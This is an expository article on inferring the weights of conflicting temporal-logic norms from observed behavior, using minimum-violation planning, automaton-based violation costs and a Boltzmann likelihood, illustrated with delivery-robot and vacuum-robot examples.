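# Inferring the weights of conflicting norms from behavior with a Boltzmann model of violation cost

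## Conflicting norms and the problem of inferring their weights

Inferring norm weights from behavior means working out, from what an agent does, how much each of its rules of conduct counts when it cannot keep them all. The problem belongs to artificial intelligence and robotics, and it combines two older lines of work. Researchers in robot planning use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, to specify what a robot must and must not do. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer the goals that would explain observed behavior. Here, a norm is a rule of conduct written as a temporal-logic formula, and its weight is a non-negative number that scales the cost of breaking it.

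Driving is the standard example of a norm conflict. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) opens with a car behind a broken-down vehicle that can stay in its lane or make progress, but not both. Most human drivers would cross the line, and an observer who sees this learns something about how the two rules compare. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, hold that such conflicts are a normal part of human social life, so an artificial agent working among people needs a principled way to resolve them.

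### Environments, trajectories and temporal logic

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz write the whole as a tuple

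$$\mathcal{M} = \langle S, A, P, s_0, \gamma, L \rangle$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, $P$ holds the transition probabilities and $s_0$ is the initial state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later costs count for less. The last item, $L$, is a labeling function: it maps each state to the set of atomic propositions that are true there, such as "the room is clean" or "the robot is on the sidewalk". An MDP with such a function is a labeled MDP. Textbook MDPs usually include a reward function too, but this one has none, because the norms do that work.

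A trajectory is the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ of states and actions that the agent goes through. A policy gives the probability of each action given the trajectory so far. The labels turn a trajectory into a sequence of sets of true propositions, and a norm is true or false of that sequence.

The norms are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if".

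| Operator | Meaning | A norm that uses it | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (next) | true at the next time step | Whenever someone orders a stop, stand still one step later | G (stopOrder → X still) |
| G (always) | true now and at every later step | Never injure a human | G ¬injured |
| F (eventually) | true now or at some later step | Deliver the parcel sooner or later | F delivered |
| U (until) | the first statement stays true until the second becomes true | Do not speak until the human has stopped talking | ¬speak U ¬talking |

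The operators can be nested, as in the first row. Another common nesting is G F, "always eventually", which requires a patrol robot to keep returning to a place.

This expressive power is one reason to write norms in logic rather than as rewards. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot capture a norm that depends on what happened several steps earlier. Kasenberg and Scheutz add that reward functions are hard to interpret and to transfer to new environments. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little argue that an agent with only a learned reward function represents which action to take but not the conflict between norms, so it cannot explain a violation by citing the norm that outweighed the one it broke.

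### When no policy can satisfy every norm

Ideally, an agent would follow a policy that is certain to satisfy all its norms. Chance events make this impossible in most environments, and an obvious fallback is the policy most likely to satisfy all the norms together.

The fallback fails when that highest probability is zero. Every policy then ties at zero, so the criterion ranks a careful policy no higher than a reckless one. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this situation a norm conflict. The term covers rules that contradict each other, but also a single norm that cannot be satisfied. For example, a robot whose only norm is "all rooms are always clean" is in a norm conflict if someone in the house keeps making messes, because no behavior available to it satisfies the norm.

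Logic alone does not easily resolve conflicts between norms. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, a single conflict between obligations implies that everything is obligatory, a result known as normative explosion. Logicians can block the proof only by weakening principles they would otherwise regard as self-evident. In *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg (2018) describes the remaining task as a search for a "least bad" course of action, which requires a way to measure how bad each option is.

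Weighted violation cost is such a measure. Each norm gets a violation cost, which is zero if the trajectory satisfies the norm and otherwise grows, roughly, with the number of time steps on which the agent has to set the norm aside. The cost of the whole trajectory $\tau$ is the weighted sum over the $N$ norms:

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = w_1 \, \text{Viol}_1(\tau) + \cdots + w_N \, \text{Viol}_N(\tau)$$

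Two policies that both have probability zero of perfect obedience can now differ in expected cost, and the agent has grounds to prefer one.

### Minimum-violation planning

Minimum-violation planning chooses the behavior with the lowest expected weighted violation cost. Its main precursors come from 2013 work on autonomous cars. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) attached a reward to each LTL formula and searched for the trajectory with the highest total reward. A trajectory received the reward only if it fully satisfied the formula, so a brief violation counted the same as a long one. In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) took duration into account, with a planner that breaks only the lowest-priority rules and for the shortest time.

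Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended the idea to vehicles with continuous dynamics. One of their simulations shows how an added rule and its weight can change a car's path. The car had to get past two obstacles in its lane. With rules against using the sidewalk and driving in the wrong direction, it pulled out around the first obstacle, returned to its lane and did the same for the second. The researchers then added a rule against crossing the dotted center line, with a weight of 10 against 1 for the direction rule. Weaving in and out now scored 87.4 and staying out between the obstacles scored 84.1, so the car stayed out. The group also ran the planner on an autonomous golf cart at the National University of Singapore, where it steered around a stalled car at about 10 kilometers an hour.

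These planners combined weights with priorities. Reyes Castro and colleagues sorted their rules into classes and added up weights only within a class. They ranked the classes in a priority order, which means that no gain on a lower norm can justify a loss on a higher one. The sidewalk rule ranked above the rule against crossing a solid line, and both ranked above the rest. Weights and priority orders are both still in use. Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems*, give every rule a weight and a priority, while the 2026 planner for the broken-down vehicle puts all its rules in a single strict order.

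The 2013 planners assume a deterministic world in which each action has one known outcome. Kasenberg and Scheutz carried the approach over to MDPs. Their planner treats suspension, which means ignoring a norm for one time step at a price equal to its weight, as a further choice that the agent makes alongside its ordinary action. They tried it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

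| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| N1: keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| N2: do not get damaged | 200 |
| N3: do not injure humans or allow them to come to harm | 40,000 |
| N4: do not talk to humans while they are speaking | 5 |

The robot works in two rooms. In most scenarios, a simulated human changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step and makes a new mess with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.99. With N1 as its only norm, the robot vacuums for as long as its battery allows and then docks to recharge. Docking leaves the floors dirty for a while, but the robot could never clean them again if its battery died.

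In the second scenario, the robot's room has a puddle that will dry by itself in three time steps. Vacuuming up the water would damage the robot. Waiting suspends N1 for those three steps, at a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, while breaking N2 would cost 200, so the robot waits. If the human makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes to clean there.

Broken glass reverses the outcome. It does not dry up, it damages a robot that vacuums it, and it injures the human if they enter the room. Ignoring it for even one step has a violation cost of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it and accepts the damage, which has a cost of 200. The weights are the same as before, and only the options available in the environment have changed.

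In the last scenario, the robot can also warn the human, who may be on the phone. Reaching the human takes one step, and the call is still going on with probability 0.8, so the expected violation cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 under N1. The total of 103.96 is below the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass. This choice depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the dirty floor alone would add 200, and vacuuming would have the lower violation cost.

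Kasenberg and Scheutz picked the four weights by hand, so the scenarios show that sensible weights lead to sensible conduct, but not how a designer should choose them. Inferring the weights from behavior also seems hard, because given the figures for the puddle, the robot would have waited whether N2 had a weight of 20 or of 20,000.

### The inverse problem

People who drive or behave well often cannot say how they trade one consideration against another. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the general problem of recovering a reward function from observed optimal behavior. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) addressed tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off different aims. The paper assumes that the expert maximizes a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only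 has to find the weights.

Kasenberg and Scheutz use norms where Abbeel and Ng used features. In their inverse problem, the observer has the norms, written as LTL formulas, and a finite set of trajectories from a demonstrator, the agent whose behavior is under study. The observer must find the vector of weights that best explains the trajectories. Kasenberg and Scheutz require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, since multiplying them all by the same constant would not change the demonstrator's best behavior. Their algorithm searches for weights under which near-optimal norm-following most closely matches the observed behavior.

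A demonstrator who can satisfy every norm without giving anything up reveals nothing about the norms' relative weights, so the informative observations are those in which norms conflict or the demonstrator has to sacrifice something else to follow them. But Kasenberg also counts conflict among the things that make norms hard to learn from behavior, because the observed behavior may be a compromise between inconsistent principles that fully expresses none of them. Looking back on this line of work, Scheutz and Little judge that the methods were feasible only in small domains.

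The observer also needs a model of how the demonstrator errs. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) stress in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that real behavior is imperfect. Often no single set of weights makes all of it optimal, so a model that permits only optimal choices would give the data probability zero. Many sets of weights, including all zeros, can also make the same behavior optimal, so a test of optimality can't distinguish between them. A noisy model such as the Boltzmann model, in which trajectories with higher violation costs are less likely but never impossible, can also use how often the demonstrator makes each choice.

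### A delivery robot with three routes

In a small example of the inverse problem, a delivery robot carries parcels across a campus under two norms. Norm 1 is to keep off the grass, written in LTL as G ¬onGrass. Norm 2 is to deliver the parcel by the deadline, written as G (deadlinePassed → delivered), which means that at every step after the deadline, the parcel has already arrived. The robot's moves always succeed, so its choice of route fixes the whole trajectory.

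Three routes lead to the door. Each has a violation vector, which lists its violation cost for each norm. Here the first entry is the number of time steps on the grass and the second is the number of time steps by which the parcel is late, both without discounting.

| Route | What happens | Violation vector | Times observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cuts straight across the lawn and arrives on time | (2, 0) | 1 |
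| B | follows the paved path all the way round and arrives three steps late | (0, 3) | 6 |
| C | clips a corner of the lawn and arrives one step late | (1, 1) | 3 |

No route has the vector (0, 0), so the two norms conflict on every trip. An observer who knows the map, the deadline and both norms watches ten deliveries, one by route A, six by route B and three by route C. The observer does not know $w_1$, the weight of keeping off the grass, or $w_2$, the weight of not being late.

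## Violation cost and the automaton that tracks it

The delivery robot's violation vectors count time steps, and for norms this simple an observer could read the counts from a log of the trip. Norms that depend on earlier events need a more general definition of violation cost. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) proposed one in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* for a related problem in which the observer does not know the norm and searches for the formula that best explains the behavior. They needed a score for how closely a trajectory follows a candidate formula, because a yes-or-no test would not distinguish a brief violation from a long one.

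### Deleting time steps

Their score counts how many time steps someone would have to delete before the rest of the trajectory satisfied the formula. Let $N$ be a set of time steps, and let $\tau \setminus N$ be the trajectory without them, closed up so that the remaining steps follow one another. The violation cost of a norm $\varphi$ is

$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{N \,:\, \tau \setminus N \,\models\, \varphi} \; \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t$$

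where $\models$ means "satisfies". Deleting step 0 costs 1, deleting step 1 costs $\gamma$, deleting step 2 costs $\gamma^2$ and so on. If the trajectory already satisfies the norm, $N$ is empty and the cost is zero.

Suppose that the delivery robot's deadline passes at step 4, and that on route A the robot is on the grass at steps 1 and 2 and arrives at step 3. Deleting steps 1 and 2 leaves a trip with no grass, so the violation cost of norm 1 is 2 without discounting, or 0.99 + 0.9801 = 1.9701 with a discount factor of 0.99.

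Under an "eventually" norm such as F delivered, by contrast, a trip that delivers the parcel after 5,000 steps has zero violation cost, just like one that delivers it after five. If the parcel never arrives, deleting steps cannot satisfy the norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz give such cases the largest possible discounted cost, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. A designer who cares about lateness has to write the norm as G (deadlinePassed → delivered), so that every late step needs its own deletion.

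When there are several norms, each has its own set of deleted steps, and the total violation cost is the weighted sum of the separate costs, as before. Without discounting, the total is $2w_1$ for route A, $3w_2$ for route B and $w_1 + w_2$ for route C.

### From a formula to an automaton

A trajectory of 30 steps has more than a billion subsets of steps, so trying them all is impractical. An automaton makes the search manageable by breaking it into a series of small decisions.

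Standard algorithms translate any LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of a trajectory one step at a time. It consists of

$$\mathcal{D} = \langle Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F \rangle$$

Here $Q$ is a finite set of automaton states and $q_0$ is the starting state. The alphabet $\Sigma$ contains every set of propositions that can be true together. The transition function $\delta$ gives the next automaton state for each current state and set of true propositions. $F$ is a list of pairs (Fin, Inf) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts an infinite trajectory if, for at least one pair, it visits Fin only finitely often and Inf infinitely often. It accepts exactly the trajectories that satisfy the formula.

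The automaton for G ¬onGrass needs only two states, "intact" and "broken". It starts in "intact" and moves to "broken" at the first step on the grass. No transition leads back, so the automaton by itself ends in the same state after one step on the grass as after fifty.

Suspension changes this by letting the agent choose "keep" or "suspend" for each norm at every time step. If the agent keeps the norm, the automaton reads the new labels and moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is and the agent incurs a penalty. The penalty is 1 in the 2017 paper and the norm's weight in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner for conflicting norms. The suspended steps are the deleted steps of the definition, so the violation cost is the lowest total penalty of any series of choices that the automaton accepts. On route C, the robot clips the lawn at step 2 and arrives at step 5, and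 the choices with the lowest total penalty are as follows.

| Step | True propositions | Norm 1 (grass) | Norm 2 (deadline) | Price, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | keep | keep | 0 |
| 1 | none | keep | keep | 0 |
| 2 | onGrass | suspend | keep | $w_1$ |
| 3 | none | keep | keep | 0 |
| 4 | deadlinePassed | keep | suspend | $w_2$ |
| 5 | deadlinePassed, delivered | keep | keep | 0 |

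### The product with the environment

The last piece of the construction joins the automata to the environment. A joint state $(s, q_1, \ldots, q_n)$ lists the state of the world and the current state of each norm's automaton. A joint action consists of an ordinary action $a$ and one keep-or-suspend choice $\tilde{a}_i$ for each norm. The transition probabilities are

$$P^{\otimes} = \begin{cases} P(s, a, s') & \text{if, for every } i,\; q_i' = \delta_i(q_i, L(s')) \text{ when } \tilde{a}_i = \text{keep, and } q_i' = q_i \text{ when } \tilde{a}_i = \text{suspend} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

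The environment is therefore the only source of randomness, and the automata update deterministically in response. Kasenberg and Scheutz also add a dummy state before step 0, so that the agent can suspend a norm that the starting state already breaks. The result is an ordinary MDP with a cost on each transition, so standard planning methods apply.

However, the number of states and actions grows exponentially with the number of norms. Two norms with two-state automata multiply the number of states by four and give four versions of every action. Ten such norms would multiply both by 1,024. A single complicated norm can also make the model large, since the size of a Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses a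 different type of automaton, partly because its size is only exponential for many formulas.

No single time step breaks a norm such as G F atGate ("keep returning to the gate"), so a robot could put off its next visit forever without suspending anything. The planner therefore looks for end components, sets of joint states where the robot can stay forever and keep visiting every state in the set. An end component is accepting if visiting all of its states infinitely often meets the Rabin condition of every norm. Joint states that cannot lead to an accepting end component receive the maximum cost. Without that rule, "keep" would always be the lowest-cost choice and every violation cost would be zero.

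Suspension can create accepting end components that the ordinary product lacks. Cai and colleagues soften their norms for the same purpose. In their example, a robot must keep visiting two regions, but obstacles surround one of them. They relax the product so that the robot may revise its plan, and penalize it for the difference between the revised plan and the desired one. Their robot learns by trial and error, so it does not need the transition probabilities in advance.

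### Why memory is needed

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, illustrate the need for memory with a robot that cares for an ailing person. The robot should give care if and only if the person wants it, but the person only says so now and then. The robot has to go by the most recent signal. In LTL, the norm is

$$\begin{aligned} \text{G}\,\big(&(\text{consentGiven} \to ((\text{X careGiven}) \;\text{U}\; \text{consentWithdrawn})) \\ \wedge\; &(\text{consentWithdrawn} \to ((\neg\text{X careGiven}) \;\text{U}\; \text{consentGiven}))\big) \end{aligned}$$

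The environment's state contains three propositions: whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the person is giving consent at this step, and whether they are withdrawing it. Giving and withdrawing consent each have probability 0.1 per step and never occur together. On most steps the person does neither, so the environment's state does not show which they did last. The automaton supplies that information because it is in a different state after consent than after withdrawal.

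Kasenberg and colleagues tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could work without it. In each of 500 trials, a planner that had the norm produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps. From these, a standard algorithm inferred a reward function with one feature for each of the six environment states, and the researchers ran the optimal policy for that reward. In every trial, the policy chose the wrong action on 30 to 70 percent of time steps.

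The results center on one half because of the set-up. The next state depends only on the robot's action and the random signals, so a reward attached to states makes the same action best in every state, apart from ties. A robot with such a reward either always gives care or never does, and it is right about half the time.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, but their state partly makes up for this by recording the robot's last action. A robot that obeys each signal and otherwise repeats its last action will follow the norm perfectly, and it could learn this rule from a reward on pairs of states and actions. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against reward learning in general than against rewards that depend only on the state. The rule still can't replace the automaton, because after one mistake the robot would repeat it until the next signal. An observer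 who sees the robot giving care on a step without a signal also can't tell from the state alone whether this breaks the norm, so even computing the violation cost requires memory.

A defender of reward learning could reply that the designer should simply add the person's last signal to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues expect this objection and answer it in three ways:

- If designers are to add the right facts, they must foresee which parts of the past will matter for a norm that the robot has yet to learn. Knowing that is nearly the same as knowing the norm.
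- If they add everything that might matter, the state becomes the whole trajectory. The robot then never visits the same state twice, and the number of states is infinite.
- If the robot extends its own state as it learns each norm, it is doing what norm inference does. The automaton stores just the history that the formula needs. A recurrent neural network might also do the job, but people would find it harder to interpret.

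This is a good reply when the norms are unknown. When the observer has the formulas and lacks only their weights, as with the delivery robot, the first point is no longer persuasive, because the formulas show what to remember. The right solution is then to add that information to the state, which the product construction does automatically. Either way, someone has to supply propositions such as "consentGiven". Kasenberg and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic, but point out that reward learning usually depends on hand-picked features too.

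### Reading an observed trajectory

An observer sees the demonstrator's states and actions but not its keep-or-suspend choices, which may be only a bookkeeping device, so the observer has to find the lowest-cost choices that fit the behavior. Suppose the person withdraws consent at step 10, but the robot still gives care that shows up at steps 11 and 12. The robot may have registered the refusal and suspended the norm twice, at an undiscounted cost of 2. Or it may have suspended the norm once, at step 10, which leaves the automaton in the "care wanted" state. The cost is then only 1, but if the robot now stops giving care, every further step without care will need a suspension.

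Which reading is cheaper depends on what happens next, so the algorithm in the 2017 paper carries both forward. For each automaton state $q$ that the demonstrator could be in, it stores the lowest cost $C_t(q)$ of getting there by time $t$, and it updates these figures at every step. At the end of the trajectory, at time $T$, the estimate is

$$\min_q \left[ C_T(q) + \gamma^{T+1} \, V_{\text{rand}}(s_T, q) \right]$$

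where the minimum leaves out hopeless states and $V_{\text{rand}}$ is the expected violation cost if the demonstrator acts at random from then on. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that this is probably false. They prefer it to assuming continued obedience, which would make any candidate norm look better than the observed behavior warrants. The partition function requires a sum over paths through the same product, which a later section explains.

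For a policy $\pi$, the expected cost satisfies a recursive equation. With one norm and a suspension price of 1, it is

$$V(s,q) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, q) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \, \min\{\, 1 + \gamma V(s', q),\;\; \gamma V(s', \delta(q, L(s'))) \,\}$$

The first option in the braces is to suspend the norm and the second is to keep it. The minimum comes after the sum over next states because the agent sees the next state before it chooses. If it had to choose beforehand, it might incur the violation cost of suspending a norm that it turned out not to break.

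Violation cost can also make an unlucky demonstrator look indifferent to a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a world with one good and one bad state, in which trying to reach the good state succeeds with probability 0.01 and not trying always fails. Their demonstrator followed the norm "always good" and tried at every step, but succeeded only once in three ten-step trajectories. When they scored only the states it visited, "always good" scored the same as a formula that no trajectory can satisfy, and in 18 of 20 runs the search returned only the unsatisfiable formula. When they instead scored the demonstrator's actions by expected violation cost, the search found the correct norm in all 20 runs.

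Mistaken or incomplete beliefs cause a similar problem. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes a self-driving car that should move right for an emergency vehicle, with weight 1, but must not do so if a cyclist is there, with weight 2. The car does not know whether there is a cyclist. Staying has a certain violation cost of 1 and moving has a possible cost of 2, so the car stays under the paper's worst-case rule. If the lane was empty, moving would have had no violation cost. An observer who considered only the facts, and not what the car knew, would conclude that it had broken a norm for no reason, and could easily infer the wrong weight for that norm. The delivery robot avoids both problems because its moves always succeed and it knows the map.

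### Other ways of counting

Another way to measure how badly a trajectory breaks a norm is to count the people or things affected rather than the deleted steps. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) does this for a robot that goes shopping for glasses and a watch but can afford only one of them. The rule against shoplifting applies to each object separately, and its violation cost is the number of objects for which it is broken. Leaving with both items unpaid therefore has a violation cost of 2. Counting deleted steps would give 1, because the robot walks out only once. However, counting objects ignores time, so blocking one wheelchair user would have the same violation cost whether it lasted a second or an hour.

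Violations of driving rules are often measured by physical quantities instead. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, measures a collision by kinetic energy and a speeding violation by the square of the largest excess over the limit. It counts time steps for leaving the lane, much as the deletion measure would. For keeping a safe distance from other vehicles, it compares the largest shortfall on the trip with the sum of all the shortfalls. The largest shortfall favors trips without any extreme violation, while the sum penalizes a car that is slightly too close all the time.

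Engesser and Ciabattoni use the coarsest count, in which the agent makes one decision and each norm it breaks adds its weight once. This handles contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after an agent has broken another norm, such as a robot's duty to report that it has driven on the grass. Breaking both norms always has a higher violation cost than breaking only the first, whatever their positive weights, so the robot still has a reason to report. The deletion measure also handles these obligations, because suspending one norm does not suspend any other. The weights matter once reporting would break a third norm, for instance by making the next parcel late.

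To see the differences, suppose a robot must stay at least one meter away from pedestrians. On one trip it hits someone, on another it passes thirty people at 0.9 meters, and on a third it passes one person at that distance. Each encounter lasts one time step, and there is no discounting.

| What the measure counts | Hits one person | Passes thirty people at 0.9 m | Passes one person at 0.9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
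| Deleted time steps | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| People affected | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Sum of shortfalls, in meters | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Largest shortfall, in meters | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whether the norm is broken at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only measuring by the largest shortfall ranks the collision as worse than thirty close passes, but it treats thirty close passes the same as one. The practical remedy is to give collisions their own norm with a much larger weight, as Kasenberg and Scheutz did for injuries to humans in their vacuum-robot scenarios. How serious a breach is then depends on how the designer divides conduct into norms, and the count within each norm can stay simple. A weight also has no meaning without its unit, because a weight of 5 per time step expresses a different priority from a weight of 5 per person.

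The choice of measure made little difference in one comparison. Chang and colleagues compared their rules with human preferences between pairs of driving trajectories in 92 scenarios. The rules matched human preferences on 80.97 percent of the pairs when they used the largest distance shortfall and on 80.92 percent when they used the sum, and only six of the rules' preferences changed. Checking only whether the center of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road had more effect, changing 69 preferences and lowering agreement to 78.95 percent.

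These figures suggest that what counts as a violation can matter more than how to add violations up. But the benchmark ranks its rules by priority, so it uses the size of a violation only to compare two trajectories under the same rule. In a weighted sum, every change in size affects the total, so the choice between the largest value and the sum could matter much more than in the benchmark.

### Duration and discounting

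Kasenberg and colleagues explicitly assume that breaking a norm for longer is worse. This is plausible for many norms, and the deletion measure follows it exactly for a norm of the form "always p", but it may not for norms with a trigger. If the person refuses care once and the robot carries on until they next consent, a hundred steps later, the lowest-cost solution is to delete the single step on which they refused, so the hundred steps of unwanted care have an undiscounted cost of 1. If the person had refused five times, the cost would be 5, because the measure counts ignored refusals here. A designer who wants to count the steps of unwanted care could add a proposition that stays true from each refusal until the next consent, and forbid care while it is true.

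Labels also determine whether harm counts once or at every step. In the broken-glass scenario, the robot accepts damage at a violation cost of 200, which assumes that "damaged" is true for only one step. If it stayed true forever afterwards, the same norm with the same weight would have a violation cost of 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000.

Discounting is harder to defend. Its purpose is technical, because without it any policy that breaks a norm forever would have an infinite cost, however well or badly the agent behaves in other respects. But discounting also implies that a violation is less wrong because it happens later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation counts for half as much after 69 steps and for about one percent as much after 458. The vacuum robot's weights are 40,000 for injuring a human and 200 for damaging itself, so an injury 528 steps from now (under nine minutes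 if a step lasts one second) counts for less than damage to the robot today.

Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call the practice "debatable". They consider two alternatives and find faults in both. A finite horizon keeps the total finite, but it is also short-sighted because it ignores everything after a fixed time. The average cost per time step over an infinite future is not short-sighted, but it gives no weight to temporary violations. A robot that injured somebody on its first day and behaved perfectly afterward would have an average cost of zero. They suggest that a hybrid might work better and leave it to future work.

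One could also interpret the discount factor as the probability that the task continues for another step. A later violation would then count for less only because it might never happen. This is reasonable if the task has a constant chance of ending at each step, but the vacuum scenarios include no such chance.

An observer inferring weights can often avoid the problem, because observed trajectories are finite and so are their undiscounted costs. But the demonstrator may still discount. The robot is on the grass at steps 1 and 2 on route A, and late at steps 4, 5 and 6 on route B. A discount factor of 0.9 lowers the violation cost from 2 to 1.71 for route A and from 3 to about 1.78 for route B, so a demonstrator with equal weights would be almost indifferent between the routes. An observer who assumed no discounting would explain that indifference by setting $2w_1 = 3w_2$, and would wrongly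 conclude that keeping off the grass matters one and a half times as much as being on time.

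## The Boltzmann likelihood of a trajectory

Violation costs alone do not predict behavior. If the delivery robot's weights are $w = (3, 1)$, route A has a total cost of 6, route B of 3 and route C of 4. A perfect cost minimizer would take route B on every trip, yet the robot took it on only six trips out of ten. The Boltzmann model allows for this by turning costs into probabilities. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

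$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-\beta \, w \cdot v(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(-\beta \, w \cdot v(\tau'))$$

Here $v(\tau)$ is the violation vector, so $w \cdot v(\tau)$ is the weighted violation cost. The inverse temperature $\beta \ge 0$ sets how strongly costs affect the choice of trajectory. The partition function $Z$ adds up the exponential terms of all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities sum to one. The name "Boltzmann" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy.

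For the three routes at $\beta = 1$, the exponential terms are $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$, $e^{-3} \approx 0.0498$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.0183$, which add up to $Z \approx 0.0706$. Dividing each term by $Z$ gives the route probabilities, shown in the table alongside those for other values of $\beta$.

| Route | Cost at w = (3, 1) | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 | Share of the ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
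| A | 6 | 0.333 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.0000003 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 0.333 | 0.547 | 0.705 | 0.993 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.259 | 0.007 | 0.3 |

The ratio between two routes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their costs, so adding the same amount to every route's cost would not change the probabilities. At $\beta = 1$, each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability relative to the other routes by $e$, or about 2.7.

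The formula contains $\beta$ and $w$ only as a product, so weights of (3, 1) at $\beta = 0.5$ give the same probabilities as weights of (1.5, 0.5) at $\beta = 1$. For this reason, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) omits $\beta$ and uses the scale of the reward to set how strongly the model favors higher-reward trajectories.

If the trips are independent, the likelihood of all ten is the product of their probabilities. With weights of (3, 1), this is about $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ at $\beta = 1$ and $8.7 \times 10^{-14}$ at $\beta = 5$. The larger $\beta$ makes the six trips by route B more probable, but it makes the other four so improbable that the whole record becomes almost a billion times less likely. Fitting the weights means finding the ones that make this product as large as possible.

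### Derivation from maximum entropy

Many formulas besides the exponential would also make costly trajectories rarer. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy. According to this principle, someone who knows only a few averages should choose the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with them. Entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau) \ln P(\tau)$, measures how spread out a distribution is.

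Suppose that an observer knows the demonstrator's average violation cost $\bar{v}_i$ for each norm $i$ and nothing else. The problem is then to maximize the entropy subject to

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau) \, v_i(\tau) = \bar{v}_i \;\text{ for every norm } i, \qquad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

The standard method attaches a multiplier $\lambda_i$ to each average and a multiplier $\mu$ to the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

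$$-\ln P(\tau) - 1 - \mu - \sum_i \lambda_i v_i(\tau) = 0$$

and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i v_i(\tau)\right)}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{1 + \mu}$$

Setting $\lambda_i = \beta w_i$ gives the Boltzmann model, so the weights, scaled by $\beta$, are the multipliers on the averages. Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which the entropy would rise if the demonstrator's average violation of norm $i$ were allowed to grow.

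In the delivery example, the ten trips average 0.5 steps on the grass and 2.1 steps of lateness. Only the probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the three routes give these averages, so the maximum entropy principle isn't needed to choose between distributions. It would be needed if the robot could clip either of two corners of the lawn, both with the violation vector (1, 1). The averages would then fix the total probability of clipping a corner, but not how to divide it between the two. Maximum entropy divides it equally because the two corners have the same violation vector.

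*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a second justification, which treats prediction as a game. An opponent picks the true distribution from all those that agree with the known averages, and the predictor loses more the less probability it gave to the outcome. The maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the predictor's worst-case expected loss.

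Both arguments concern what an observer should assume, and both depend on the averages being the right quantities to hold fixed. If the observer instead fixed the average squared lateness, the model would count a trip three steps late nine times as much as a trip one step late. Neither argument shows that people actually choose with these frequencies, which is an empirical question for a later section.

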